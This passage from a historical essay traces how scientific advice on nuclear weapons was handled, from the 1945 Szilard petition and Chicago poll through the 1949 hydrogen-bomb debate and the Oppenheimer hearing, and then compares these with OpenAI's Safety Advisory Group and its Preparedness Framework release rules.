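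An unknown engineer apparently got a more attentive reading from Stimson than Franck's committee did three weeks later, and he had written before the Interim Committee voted. But Stimson could admire the letter's logic without acting on it, and he had no obligation to answer it or put it on an agenda.

Mitchell calls Brewster the project's only true whistleblower. The term fits loosely, because Brewster wrote to the government through the Army and told the public nothing. He later claimed that agents had followed him and tapped his telephone, but nobody arrested him. Rabinowitch, who drafted the Franck Report, seriously considered going public because he believed Americans should know what their leaders were about to do. Mitchell found no record of anyone else who came close. In an earlier version of the story, *The untold story of the only A-bomb whistleblower OC Brewster*, Mitchell (2020)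 suggests that this was because anyone who leaked faced serious criminal charges and most of the workforce did not know that it was building a bomb.

### Szilard's visit to Byrnes

In 1939 Szilard drafted a letter to Roosevelt about the urgency of atomic research and persuaded Einstein to sign it. He tried the same approach in March 1945, when he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt and Einstein wrote to ask the president to see him. Szilard complained in the memorandum that people thought about the bomb mainly in terms of the present war, although its role in the following years would be far more important. He warned that an enemy could smuggle bombs in along the country's long coastline, drive them into its cities and set them off later. Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's new letter unopened on his desk.

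Szilard then tried to reach Truman through an acquaintance with connections in Kansas City, where Truman had begun his political career. He instead got an appointment with James Byrnes, whom Truman had already chosen as his next Secretary of State. In late May Szilard went to see Byrnes with Harold Urey, a chemist at Columbia University, and Walter Bartky, an assistant director at the Met Lab.

Szilard later recalled that Byrnes was worried about Soviet control of Poland, Romania and Hungary and thought that an American bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". This account rests on Szilard's memory, but it fits Stimson's conversation with Truman on 6 June about what to demand from Moscow. Byrnes also refused to show Truman the memorandum, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

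Byrnes was probably the most useful person Szilard could have met, apart from the president. The notes of the Interim Committee's meeting on 1 June record that Byrnes proposed the recommendation to use the bomb, and some historians cited by Byers believe that he and Truman made the decision later that day. Yet Szilard's meeting with Byrnes changed nothing, because Szilard feared an arms race with the Russians, while Byrnes hoped the bomb would give him power over them.

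Some of the Chicago scientists tried to get an ally onto the Scientific Panel. Franck, Szilard, Bartky and the physicist Eugene Wigner were among those who signed an 11 June letter asking Stimson to add Urey. They cited Urey's expertise in separating isotopes and his part in the wartime work. When the Panel reported five days later, it still had its original four members.

### The two versions of the petition

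By July Szilard no longer expected to stop the bombing. Telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos had suddenly been cut off, and he took this to mean that a test was near. He decided that scientists should at least record their opposition on moral grounds.

In his draft of 3 July, Szilard asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war" (Szilard, 1945, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*). He described the bomb as primarily a means for the "ruthless annihilation of cities" and added that American aircraft over Japan were already using methods that the American public had condemned when Germany used them on English cities. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed the draft. Others objected to the wording, so Szilard rewrote it to win more support.

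In the final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) cut both the annihilation passage and the comparison with Germany. He put more weight on the future, warning that cities everywhere would be in danger of "sudden annihilation" if rival powers held such weapons without control. He argued that America's lead in atomic power therefore carried an "obligation of restraint".

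The request changed too. The signers now asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing those terms, had refused them. If Japan refused, they wanted him to decide himself whether to use the bomb, weighing the moral responsibilities involved. They accepted that the country might then be forced to use it.

Mitchell says the petition may have asked for a demonstration, but the final text does not mention one. Its emphasis on surrender terms makes it closer to the proposals of Grew and Bard than to the Franck Report. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed the petition.

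A defender of Truman could argue that he largely met the petition's main condition, since the Allies published terms for Japan in the Potsdam Declaration on 26 July and Japan did not accept them. But the Army had issued the order to attack on 25 July, and the declaration said nothing explicit about the emperor. A draft had promised to keep him, and Burr notes that Byrnes was inclined to reject that passage.

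Szilard and 69 others signed the final version of the petition, although Compton remembered Szilard telling him there were 67 signers. They included Wigner, Bartky and the director of the biology division, but eleven of the seventy had "junior" in their job titles and nine more were research assistants. The petition showed how far the unease had spread within the laboratory, but few of its signers had much influence in Washington.

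### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

Wigner took the petition to the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The microbiologist Howard Gest, who signed there as a young chemist, later searched the government's files to find out what had happened to it. Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* counts 67 signatures on a separate Oak Ridge text, correcting an earlier figure of 88.

Unlike Szilard's petition, the Oak Ridge petition asked the United States to describe and demonstrate the bomb's power before using it "without restriction", and to give Japan time to consider the consequences of fighting on. Another eighteen people signed a version dated 13 July, which said the bomb should be used only if Japan had been given convincing warnings of a new weapon and a chance to surrender on terms that allowed it to develop peacefully, and if America's allies shared responsibility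 for the attack. Gest counted about 152 signatures in total, including those from Chicago.

Other staff sent a counter-petition to the administration of the Clinton Laboratories, arguing that soldiers risking their lives were entitled to any weapon that would save even a few of them. They also complained that Szilard's petition had endangered the project's security. The military authorities seem to have shared this worry, and they stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge because it implied that the project had a usable bomb.

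At Los Alamos the petition hardly circulated. Szilard had sent it to the physicist Edward Teller, who refused to help. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) wrote, "I decided to do nothing." He wrote that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience" because the work was so terrible that no amount of protest would save the scientists' souls.

Years later Teller gave a different explanation, telling the interviewer S. L. Sanger that Oppenheimer had talked him out of supporting the petition by saying that scientists had no business applying political pressure and knew too little about it. Teller said he was ashamed that Oppenheimer had succeeded. Some accounts say that Oppenheimer banned the petition, but Gest concludes that he only dissuaded Teller. Gest also cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who found evidence that the two men had never disagreed about the petition.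 Teller's 1945 letter partly supports Sherwin, since it presents the decision as Teller's own. Oppenheimer may have pushed him towards a view he already partly held.

If Teller remembered the conversation correctly, Oppenheimer was applying a stricter rule to Teller than to himself. A few weeks earlier, Oppenheimer had signed the Scientific Panel's memorandum in favour of military use. Unlike the petitioners, who had not been asked for their views, the Panel was responding to a request from Stimson.

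Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, heard about the petition and thought it was a good idea. But she did not think it could succeed, because she believed the military had decided long before to use the bomb "no matter what".

### The poll of Chicago scientists

Compton also asked Farrington Daniels, the Met Lab's director, to find out what the staff thought. Daniels (1945) explained the procedure to Compton in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*. He took extracts from Compton's letter to eight section chiefs, who each showed the questions to some members of their groups. Each person put the number of the option closest to their view in an envelope. Daniels did not include the Argonne Laboratory or the Patent Division, and about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted.

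The date of the Chicago poll is uncertain. Daniels wrote that everyone voted on Thursday, 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. Thursday, 12 July, would fit Ptak (2008), which places the poll before the bomb test in New Mexico on 16 July.

Voters chose which of five procedures was closest to their own preference for how "any new weapons that may develop should be used in the Japanese war", according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*. The question's wording implied that the weapons would be used, although two of the options ruled out military use.

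| Option | Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the weapon in whatever way would, in military terms, be "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender" with the fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
| 2 | Give "a military demonstration in Japan", then offer another chance to surrender "before full use of the weapon" | 69 | 46% |
| 3 | Give "an experimental demonstration in this country" with Japanese representatives watching, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
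| 4 | "Withhold military use of the weapons", but show what they can do in a public "experimental demonstration" | 16 | 11% |
| 5 | Keep all work on the new weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

These answers can support opposite conclusions. Options 1, 2 and 3 all allowed military use at some stage, and together they received 131 of the 150 votes, or 87 percent. Options 2, 3 and 4 all called for some kind of demonstration before any full use of the bomb, and together they received 124 votes, or 83 percent. The 108 people who chose option 2 or 3 count in both totals.

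*Unexpected Opposition*, a short account on the Atomic Archive website, suggests that someone manipulated the results to produce the 87 percent figure. But the arithmetic is correct, and the figure misleads only if a reader takes it as support for the July 1945 plan to attack without a demonstration or a specific warning. Fifteen percent chose Option 1, the only option that clearly allowed that plan.

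The larger difficulty is that option 2, the most popular answer, is ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over empty country to impress Japan's leaders or an attack on a real military target. The phrase "before full use" suggests that the demonstration might itself be a limited use of the bomb. Options 3 and 4 refer to an "experimental" demonstration, so whoever wrote the ballot probably meant something different by a "military" one.

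The result depends on how those 69 votes are interpreted. If option 2 meant a harmless demonstration, 83 percent of the voters wanted one before any attack. If it meant an attack on a military target, only 37 percent (the 55 people who chose option 3 or 4) wanted a harmless demonstration, and 61 percent accepted an attack on Japan as the first step. Nobody is known to have asked the voters what they meant, and they may well have meant different things.

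Even on the reading most favourable to the government, the Chicago poll did not show full support for its plan, because those who chose option 2 also wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before full use of the weapon. The United States bombed Nagasaki three days after Hiroshima.

Only 19 of the 150 people polled, or 13 percent, chose option 4 or 5, which ruled out military use. Even in Chicago, where organised dissent was strongest, most of those polled could accept an attack under some conditions. Szilard's later version of the petition, which allowed for one, was closer to their views than his original draft.

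Washington asked Compton on 23 July what he thought. Ptak quotes him as answering that his vote was "with the majority" and that the bomb should be used, but "no more drastically than needed to bring surrender". No option had a majority. Compton presumably meant option 2, which he evidently read as allowing an attack. Compton had commissioned the poll, and he was also in a position to interpret the scientists' answers for Washington.

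### How the petition failed to reach Truman

Szilard wanted the petition to go straight to the president, but colleagues persuaded him to use official channels, and Groves insisted on them. Szilard gave the papers to Compton on 19 July and asked that only someone authorised to open the president's mail should open the envelope. Compton passed them to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District from Oak Ridge, and Nichols sent them to Groves on 25 July. Groves's office did not deliver them to Stimson's office until 1 August. Stimson's assistant George Harrison put them in a secret file, where Gest later found the envelope, roughly torn open.

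Nichols recommended sending the papers to Truman "with the proper comments". He thought this would help control scientists with political ideas and keep them within "proper channels". In his covering letter, he claimed that the papers generally supported the existing plans for using the bomb, and as evidence he added the 46 percent who had chosen option 2 to the 15 percent who had chosen option 1. The letter served much the same purpose as Compton's note on the Franck Report.

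The papers spent six days with Compton and Nichols and another seven with Groves. Gest and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History both think Groves was trying to keep the petition from Truman. That is likely, because a week is a long time to send papers between two War Department offices, and Groves was also looking for evidence against Szilard that month. But the order to attack was dated 25 July, the same day as Nichols's letter, so the papers probably reached Groves too late to influence it.

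In a May 1946 memorandum, Captain Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, explained the decision not to forward the papers to the White House. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that sending the papers would serve no useful purpose, particularly since the president was abroad. He added that the scientists had had an adequate opportunity to express their views through the Scientific Panel.

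Truman's absence was a weak reason for not sending him the petition, because urgent messages could reach his party at Potsdam. Harrison's telegram about Kyoto had reached Stimson there that same month. Stimson's absence does not explain why he did not see the petition either. Gest notes that he had returned from Potsdam on 30 July, two days before it arrived.

Arneson's point about the Scientific Panel is more revealing because it shows how a formal advisory role for four scientists made it easier to ignore the objections of about 150 others. The Panel's existence gave officials a reason to say that the scientists had already been heard. But the Panel had disagreed with the Chicago dissenters, and it had written its memorandum a month before the final petition, so it could not have reported the petition's argument about surrender terms, nor had anyone asked it to.

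### The value of access without a formal role

Bernstein, whom Gest quotes, thinks that by 1945 the project had too much momentum for a petition to stop it. A recollection by Clark Clifford, later one of Truman's advisers, partly supports this view. Clifford wrote that Truman told him of considering a demonstration and deciding it would not be enough after such a terrible war. But Clifford also said nobody had ever presented Truman with a full argument for one. The recollection appeared in 1991, and Truman had good reason after the war to say he had considered the alternatives, so it is weak evidence of how he would have responded to the Chicago or Oak Ridge petitions in July 1945.

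The personal appeals were at least as effective as the petition at getting an argument to someone powerful. Bohr spoke to two heads of government, Szilard spoke to the next Secretary of State, and Brewster's letter impressed the Secretary of War. None of these appeals is known to have delayed the bombing. Stimson and Byrnes could listen and then go into a committee meeting where nobody represented the objectors. A seat on the committee would not have been enough, as Bard's failure shows, but a member could at least have raised the question before the vote.

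The petition did create a record, which was Szilard's main hope for it. In August 1945 he tried to publish it, but Groves's office had it reclassified as secret. The officer who wrote to Szilard supposed that Groves feared readers would conclude that dissent had slowed the project. The public could not read the petition until the government declassified it in September 1958.

Signing the petition may have harmed some signers' careers. Gene Dannen, who published the text of Szilard's petition with the signers' job titles, found two undated government lists that divide the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the dates they left the project. He thinks officials used the lists for retaliation, but this is an inference because neither list includes a stated purpose. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, few of the signers continued in weapons work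 after the war, because many could not get security clearances and others no longer wanted to build nuclear weapons.

Szilard later made fun of his decision to use official channels. In his story "My Trial as a War Criminal", the Soviet Union occupies New York and puts him on trial for his part in the bombing of Hiroshima. He cites the petition in his defence. The prosecutor has it struck from the record because Szilard had given it to the head of the project, who sent it through Groves's organisation, and says Szilard should have known better.

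## The General Advisory Committee and the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1954

After the war, scientists gained a more secure advisory position than any of the objectors of 1945 had held. Congress placed atomic energy under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a General Advisory Committee to advise it. In October 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Three months later Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

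This dispute was about whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which did not yet exist, rather than whether to use it. The advisers could therefore recommend that the country never make the weapon, an option that was no longer available for the atomic bomb in June 1945. They also had to judge a design that might not work.

### A committee established by law

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* had the president appoint nine committee members from civilian life, normally for six years, to advise the Commission on "scientific and technical matters". In *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*, Buckley, Conant and colleagues (1952) noted that the Act required the members to choose their own chairman and meet at least four times a year. The Act left open how they should get information and which issues to take up. They had more independence than Stimson's Scientific Panel but still had no veto.

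The members chose Oppenheimer as chairman. He had signed the Panel's 1945 memorandum in favour of military use, and two other members, Fermi and Conant, had also advised on the atomic bomb that year. The remaining members in 1949 were the physicists Isidor Rabi and Lee DuBridge, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, the metallurgist Cyril Smith, the engineer Hartley Rowe, and Oliver Buckley, the director of Bell Laboratories.

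The hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the Super, would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until the nuclei fused. Galison and Bernstein (1989) show in *In Any Light* that Oppenheimer, Fermi and Conant had all supported the idea during the war, and that the committee endorsed further research from early 1947. Very little research followed, and Teller, the Super's most persistent advocate, recalled that only three senior physicists worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a combined total of about eleven months.

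### The Commission's questions

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Truman announced it on 23 September. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, proposed an effort on the Super comparable to the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. According to TIME's *A Matter of Energy*, Strauss also urged the Commission to call its advisers into special session, so he presumably hoped they would support him.

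The Commission sent Oppenheimer its questions on 21 October. It asked whether to concentrate on atomic bombs or pursue the Super, and how much money and scientific talent the Super would require. It also asked whether one Super would be worth two, five or fifty existing weapons, and whether the United States would clearly use it. The Super seemed to need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and reactors could make tritium only with neutrons that might otherwise have produced plutonium for atomic bombs.

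Unlike the 1945 request to the Scientific Panel, these questions left the answer open. They also went well beyond science, which is relevant to the later complaint that the committee had exceeded its expertise.

### The meeting of 28–30 October

Eight of the nine members met in Washington. Seaborg was in Europe, but he had written to Oppenheimer on 14 October. In the letter he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the Super, but said he had been "unable to come to the conclusion that we should not" make one. He later explained that he had used conciliatory language to try to persuade Oppenheimer. Galison and Bernstein think his weak support would not have changed any minds at the meeting.

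The members heard from diplomats, physicists and military officers. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told them the Super's chief value would be psychological. The officers apparently had not agreed on whether the Soviet Union had suitable targets for it, or on how many atomic bombs they would give up to get it.

Several members changed their minds within days. On 21 October Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, noted in his diary that on Saturday afternoon Fermi thought the country had to explore the Super, and that Rabi disagreed with Conant, who flatly opposed it on moral grounds. By Sunday nobody present supported the crash programme. Lilienthal told Conant afterwards that without him the committee might well have favoured it, and Oppenheimer, Rabi and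 DuBridge all later confirmed his leading role. In 1945 Conant had joined the Interim Committee's unanimous vote to use the atomic bomb. This time he argued against the weapon before the members had settled their advice, and several colleagues were ready to be persuaded.

### The report and its two annexes

The General Advisory Committee (1949) objected to the Super but did not recommend disarmament. Its members wanted the Commission to study ways of producing more material for atomic bombs, develop atomic weapons for battlefield use and continue work on "boosters", atomic bombs with a little fusion fuel added.

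The committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. But it also thought the only way to find out whether a particular design worked was to build the essential parts of a bomb and explode them. If the design did work, engineers could keep increasing its power by adding deuterium, limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry.

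They were less impressed by its efficiency. Six of them expected a bomb with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb to damage only 20 to 100 times the area. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, and the area grows with the square of the radius, so a thousandfold increase in energy gives a hundredfold increase in area. The committee could not tell whether the Super would be cheaper or more expensive than atomic bombs per square mile destroyed, and it thought a small Super would not be an economical alternative to them.

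All eight members opposed an all-out effort "at the present moment" and hoped the weapon could be avoided, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Conant, Rowe, Smith, DuBridge, Buckley and Oppenheimer wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop it. In their annex they wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and "should never be produced". They thought the United States should refrain whether or not the Soviet Union did, because American work on a Super would not deter the Soviets from making one, and if they ever used it, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs.

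Fermi and Rabi used even stronger moral language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they proposed a more cautious policy. They wanted the president to say that starting a programme to develop the weapon was wrong and to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it either. They thought the United States would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. Their annex did not rule out an American programme if the Soviet Union refused to make the pledge.

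Galison and Bernstein find serious gaps in this advice. Neither group answered the other's argument. Fermi and Rabi implied that America would need the Super if the Soviet Union built one, but did not explain why atomic bombs would no longer be enough then. None of the eight explained why they had approved of slow research for over two years but turned against the weapon just as the Soviet test made others want it urgently. A defender could answer that approving a few months of theoretical work is different from approving a second Manhattan Project. That reply suits the committee's common position better than it suits the majority annex, which rejected the weapon altogether.

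### The divided Commission

The committee reported to Lilienthal, who largely agreed with it. Lilienthal (1949) put the matter before Truman in a covering letter to the commissioners' memorandum of 9 November, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*. The commissioners wrote that they normally decided on new types of weapon themselves but considered this one too important to decide alone. They also warned that Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was preparing to act and that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project".

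Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth recommended against developing the Super "at this time". Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control, and to develop the weapon if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. According to TIME, the vote had been 4–1 against Strauss until Dean joined him.

In their memorandum, the commissioners treated the committee's advice far more fairly than Compton and Nichols had treated the papers from Chicago. They attached the report and stated how the eight members had divided. But they listed the majority as supporters of the three commissioners' course, which ruled out the weapon only for the present, even though the majority had ruled it out permanently.

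The committee had therefore received an open question, answered it well before the decision, and had a sympathetic chairman to deliver its answer. But its legal role was to advise the Commission. Once the Commission passed the decision to Truman, the committee's advice became an appendix to a memorandum on which the commissioners disagreed, and the president began to hear from many other people.

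### The campaign for the Super

Some of those people had started before the committee met. Strauss had sent his memorandum of 5 October to the executive secretary of the National Security Council, who passed it to Truman a few days later. On 10 October Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee, that the Soviet Union might be ahead. They said they feared for the first time that America could lose a war. Teller warned colleagues at Los Alamos that America's situation would be hopeless if the Soviet Union demonstrated a Super first.

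Alvarez expected the committee to make the final decision. Nobody had invited him to its meeting, so he stood at the entrance to the building and watched people come and go. When Oppenheimer told him over lunch that he opposed the Super, Alvarez concluded that the programme would not go ahead and went back to California.

The bomb's supporters kept lobbying after the committee's members had gone home, which Rabi later regretted and complained was against the rules. Galison and Bernstein suggest the supporters might have replied that they had broken no secrecy rules, that Oppenheimer was lobbying too, and that they had no formal route to the decision-makers. Szilard had also tried informal routes in 1945, and failed. The difference was that Lawrence and Teller were urging senior politicians and officers to do something many of them already wanted. Karl Compton, a member of the Interim Committee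 in 1945, also wrote to Truman in favour of the Super.

McMahon made the most detailed attack on the committee's case in a letter of 21 November, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He thought the committee's members were so horrified that they had "lost contact with common sense and reality". He asked how the Super could be uniquely terrible if it was also of doubtful military value. By his figures, it would take about 143 atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one Super might destroy. He saw no moral difference between using one Super and using that many atomic bombs, or between either and the firebombing of Hamburg and Tokyo. He also rejected Fermi and Rabi's pledge, because for three years the United States had insisted on inspection and control.

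The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) gave their formal opinion two days later. They called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and wrote that military considerations "decisively outweigh" any social, psychological and moral objections. Yet earlier that month Robert LeBaron, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the Commission, had admitted that military analysts had not thought deeply about how they would use a Super. He expected uses to emerge once the weapon existed.

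Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, tried to limit what the Commission could advise on. He considered it competent to judge whether the bomb would work, how long it would take and how much material it would need. He thought the Defense Department should judge the bomb's military value and the State Department the diplomatic effects of renouncing it. He nonetheless added his own opinion that the bomb might be critically useful against an army. He also quoted a 1945 report in which the Scientific Panel had called fusion research one of the most important subjects for study. Some of the men who had written that report now sat on the General Advisory Committee, so Strauss could use it to discount the committee's advice.

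The committee met again in early December and did not change its position. By then its members were responding in writing to objections from the military and Congress, while the men they needed to persuade were discussing the question among themselves.

### Truman's decision

Truman referred the question to a special committee of the National Security Council, made up of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and Lilienthal. Only Lilienthal supported the General Advisory Committee's view. He signed the recommendation to proceed but told Truman that he had serious reservations.

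On 31 January 1950 Truman accepted the recommendation. He directed the Commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, and left it to settle the scale and pace of the work with the Defense Department (Truman 1950, letter, *President's Secretary's Files*). He announced publicly that the Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the Super, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*).

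The General Advisory Committee had already explained that only a test could settle whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. Determining feasibility, which was much the same as what the Joint Chiefs had asked for, therefore meant building a device, even though it sounded more modest than a crash programme. The special committee also saw this problem and, in a passage quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, asked whether a programme to determine feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions" that would follow. Truman ordered the two secretaries to re-examine American objectives and strategy, but work on the bomb continued in the meantime.

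The advisers got a small part of what they wanted. They and the commissioners had favoured a public statement, and the committee had wanted the public to know roughly how much destruction such a weapon would cause. The Joint Chiefs wanted secrecy, and Karl Compton thought Truman should keep his decision to himself. Truman announced the programme, then asked Lilienthal to release no further official information about it.

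The Soviet test probably did more to defeat the committee than any flaw in its report. Dean and Strauss were willing to try diplomacy, and Fermi and Rabi were willing to reconsider if it failed, so the four had the outline of a compromise in which the United States would approach Moscow before committing to the hydrogen bomb. The majority's unconditional refusal was much harder for Truman to accept, because the Soviet Union had just produced an atomic bomb sooner than many of his advisers expected. Truman did not approach Moscow before he announced his decision.

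### Technical doubts and moral objections

Critics had some reason to suspect that moral feeling had influenced the committee's technical judgement. Oppenheimer changed his recommendation between 21 and 30 October, although his view of the Super's prospects had hardly changed. Galison and Bernstein observe that members who gave the bomb a better than even chance could not have opposed it on technical grounds alone. At least one of the committee's worries was also exaggerated. The majority feared the global effects of radioactivity from a few Supers, and the commissioners thought about ten might be dangerous. Two weeks later Strauss reported that, according to new studies, it would take many hundreds.

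Yet the moral objection depended on the technical facts. A Super was worth building only if it could destroy an area much larger than most military targets, so using one near a city would kill enormous numbers of civilians. This also answers McMahon's charge of inconsistency. In his own letter, he gave the areas of Moscow and Leningrad as about 120 and 110 square miles. A bomb that could destroy 1,000 square miles would be far more dangerous to people living around a target but only slightly more useful against the target itself. McMahon replied that it could also destroy fleets, armies and scattered air bases, a fair military argument to which the committee had given little attention.

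The advisers addressed strategy because the Commission had asked them whether the country would use a Super and what it would be worth. In 1945 the Scientific Panel had denied any special competence in such matters, but officials still quoted its support for the attack. When the scientists stated their moral views openly in 1949, their opponents dismissed them as emotional. Both approaches let officials keep the advice that suited them.

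Later work at Los Alamos supported the committee's doubts about the design. In August 1950, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* still could not say whether any thermonuclear weapon was "feasible or economically sensible". New work by Teller led to a workable approach in 1951. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, largely because he thought the Soviet Union would inevitably build the bomb. His change of mind suggests that he had always been less committed than Conant to the majority's view that the bomb should "never" be built.

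The physicist Herbert York, who had directed the weapons laboratory that Teller lobbied for, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1955, although some historians count a smaller Soviet device of 1953. Lawrence and Alvarez were therefore wrong to fear that the Soviet Union was ahead. But Oppenheimer had told Alvarez that the Soviet Union would not build the Super if the United States held back, which now looks doubtful because both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 and early 1950.

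### The hearing of 1954

The committee's members were not removed for losing the argument over the Super. Five of the eight who had opposed it, including Oppenheimer, were still serving when the committee described its work in 1952. Although the law protected the committee's existence, the president chose its new members, who included John von Neumann and the chemist Willard Libby, both of whom had favoured the Super.

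Oppenheimer had left the committee by December 1953, when the Commission, now chaired by Strauss, suspended his security clearance. The Commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who had handled the Szilard petition as a colonel, signed the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's past associations with Communists, but the letter also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb and discouraging others from working on it.

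At the hearing in the spring of 1954, the Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, questioned Oppenheimer about his secret 1949 advice. In the exchange printed in TIME's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said the committee had made clear to the Commission that its opposition was not unqualified and permanent. Robb read out the sentence saying that a Super "should never be produced", and Oppenheimer conceded that the annex had opposed the programme itself and not only a crash effort. Robb also challenged his claim that the committee had been surprisingly unanimous, which Seaborg's letter left open to challenge.

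The three-man hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. Its majority described his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as disturbing. On 29 June the Commission also voted against him, 4–1, with Smyth dissenting. The Commission's majority said it based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations and was not punishing him for his opinions. Strauss, who now chaired the Commission, had been Oppenheimer's chief opponent on it in 1949, which makes that explanation hard to accept entirely.

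The Oppenheimer case probably made other advisers more careful, but the evidence is thin. The committee kept meeting, and it sent Strauss a courteous report on its late May session (General Advisory Committee, 1954). According to its minutes, members agreed that summer to continue withholding the minutes from the Commission's staff so that they could speak freely. The rule predated the hearing, but the hearing gave them a strong reason to keep it. Rabi then read them a letter he had written to the commissioners about the case. Several members approved of the letter, and the committee agreed to leave it out of the minutes.

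Oppenheimer came to regret his part in the 1949 report. In a 1957 interview he suggested that going along with Conant had been a mistake. He recalled that his secretary had been surprised by the report, because it was not the position he had taken earlier, and that she had predicted it would get him into a lot of trouble.

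## Release review at OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a standing Safety Advisory Group that advises on whether a new model is safe enough to release. Like the General Advisory Committee of 1949, the group has a written role and gives its view before the decision. But law protected the committee, and its members served long terms, whereas the group exists under a company policy that OpenAI can rewrite, and its members serve for one year at a time.

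### The rules for releasing a model

OpenAI first published its policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of ability in a model: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

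Staff first run automated tests on any model that might reach a capability threshold. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for deeper study, such as attacks by human experts or tests by outside organisations.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards, and the group judges whether these reduce the risk enough. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or, if it finds the safeguards inadequate, propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the same options. Neither text lists a simple recommendation against release. The group is also supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

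The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no veto and no power to "filibuster".

The board of directors has more power. Under the framework, it "may reverse a decision" or order a different course, but its Safety and Security Committee can only review decisions and require reports from the executives. Neither has to approve a release beforehand, so they might act only after the public has the model.

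The Safety Advisory Group has some control over how OpenAI frames the question, because it approves the company's accounts of how a model could cause severe harm and decides unclear cases about whether the framework covers a model. The Scientific Panel of 1945 had no comparable power. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected violations. A chemist in Chicago in 1945 could not have asked what the Interim Committee had advised, because of compartmentalisation.

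The rules allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other company. A reviewer could therefore face an argument like the one the hydrogen bomb's supporters made in 1949, that restraint achieves little if a rival goes ahead.

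### High and Critical cyber capability

The framework has two thresholds for cyber capability. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing obstacles to carrying out cyberattacks on a large scale. It might do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in real operations.

A model reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks (zero-day exploits) without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

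For a High model, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against misuse before releasing it to the public. It must also protect the model from theft during development and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. For a Critical model, OpenAI must have safeguards against severe harm in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. Until it has specified those safeguards, the framework requires it to "halt further development". In 2025 OpenAI had not specified them and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

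### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

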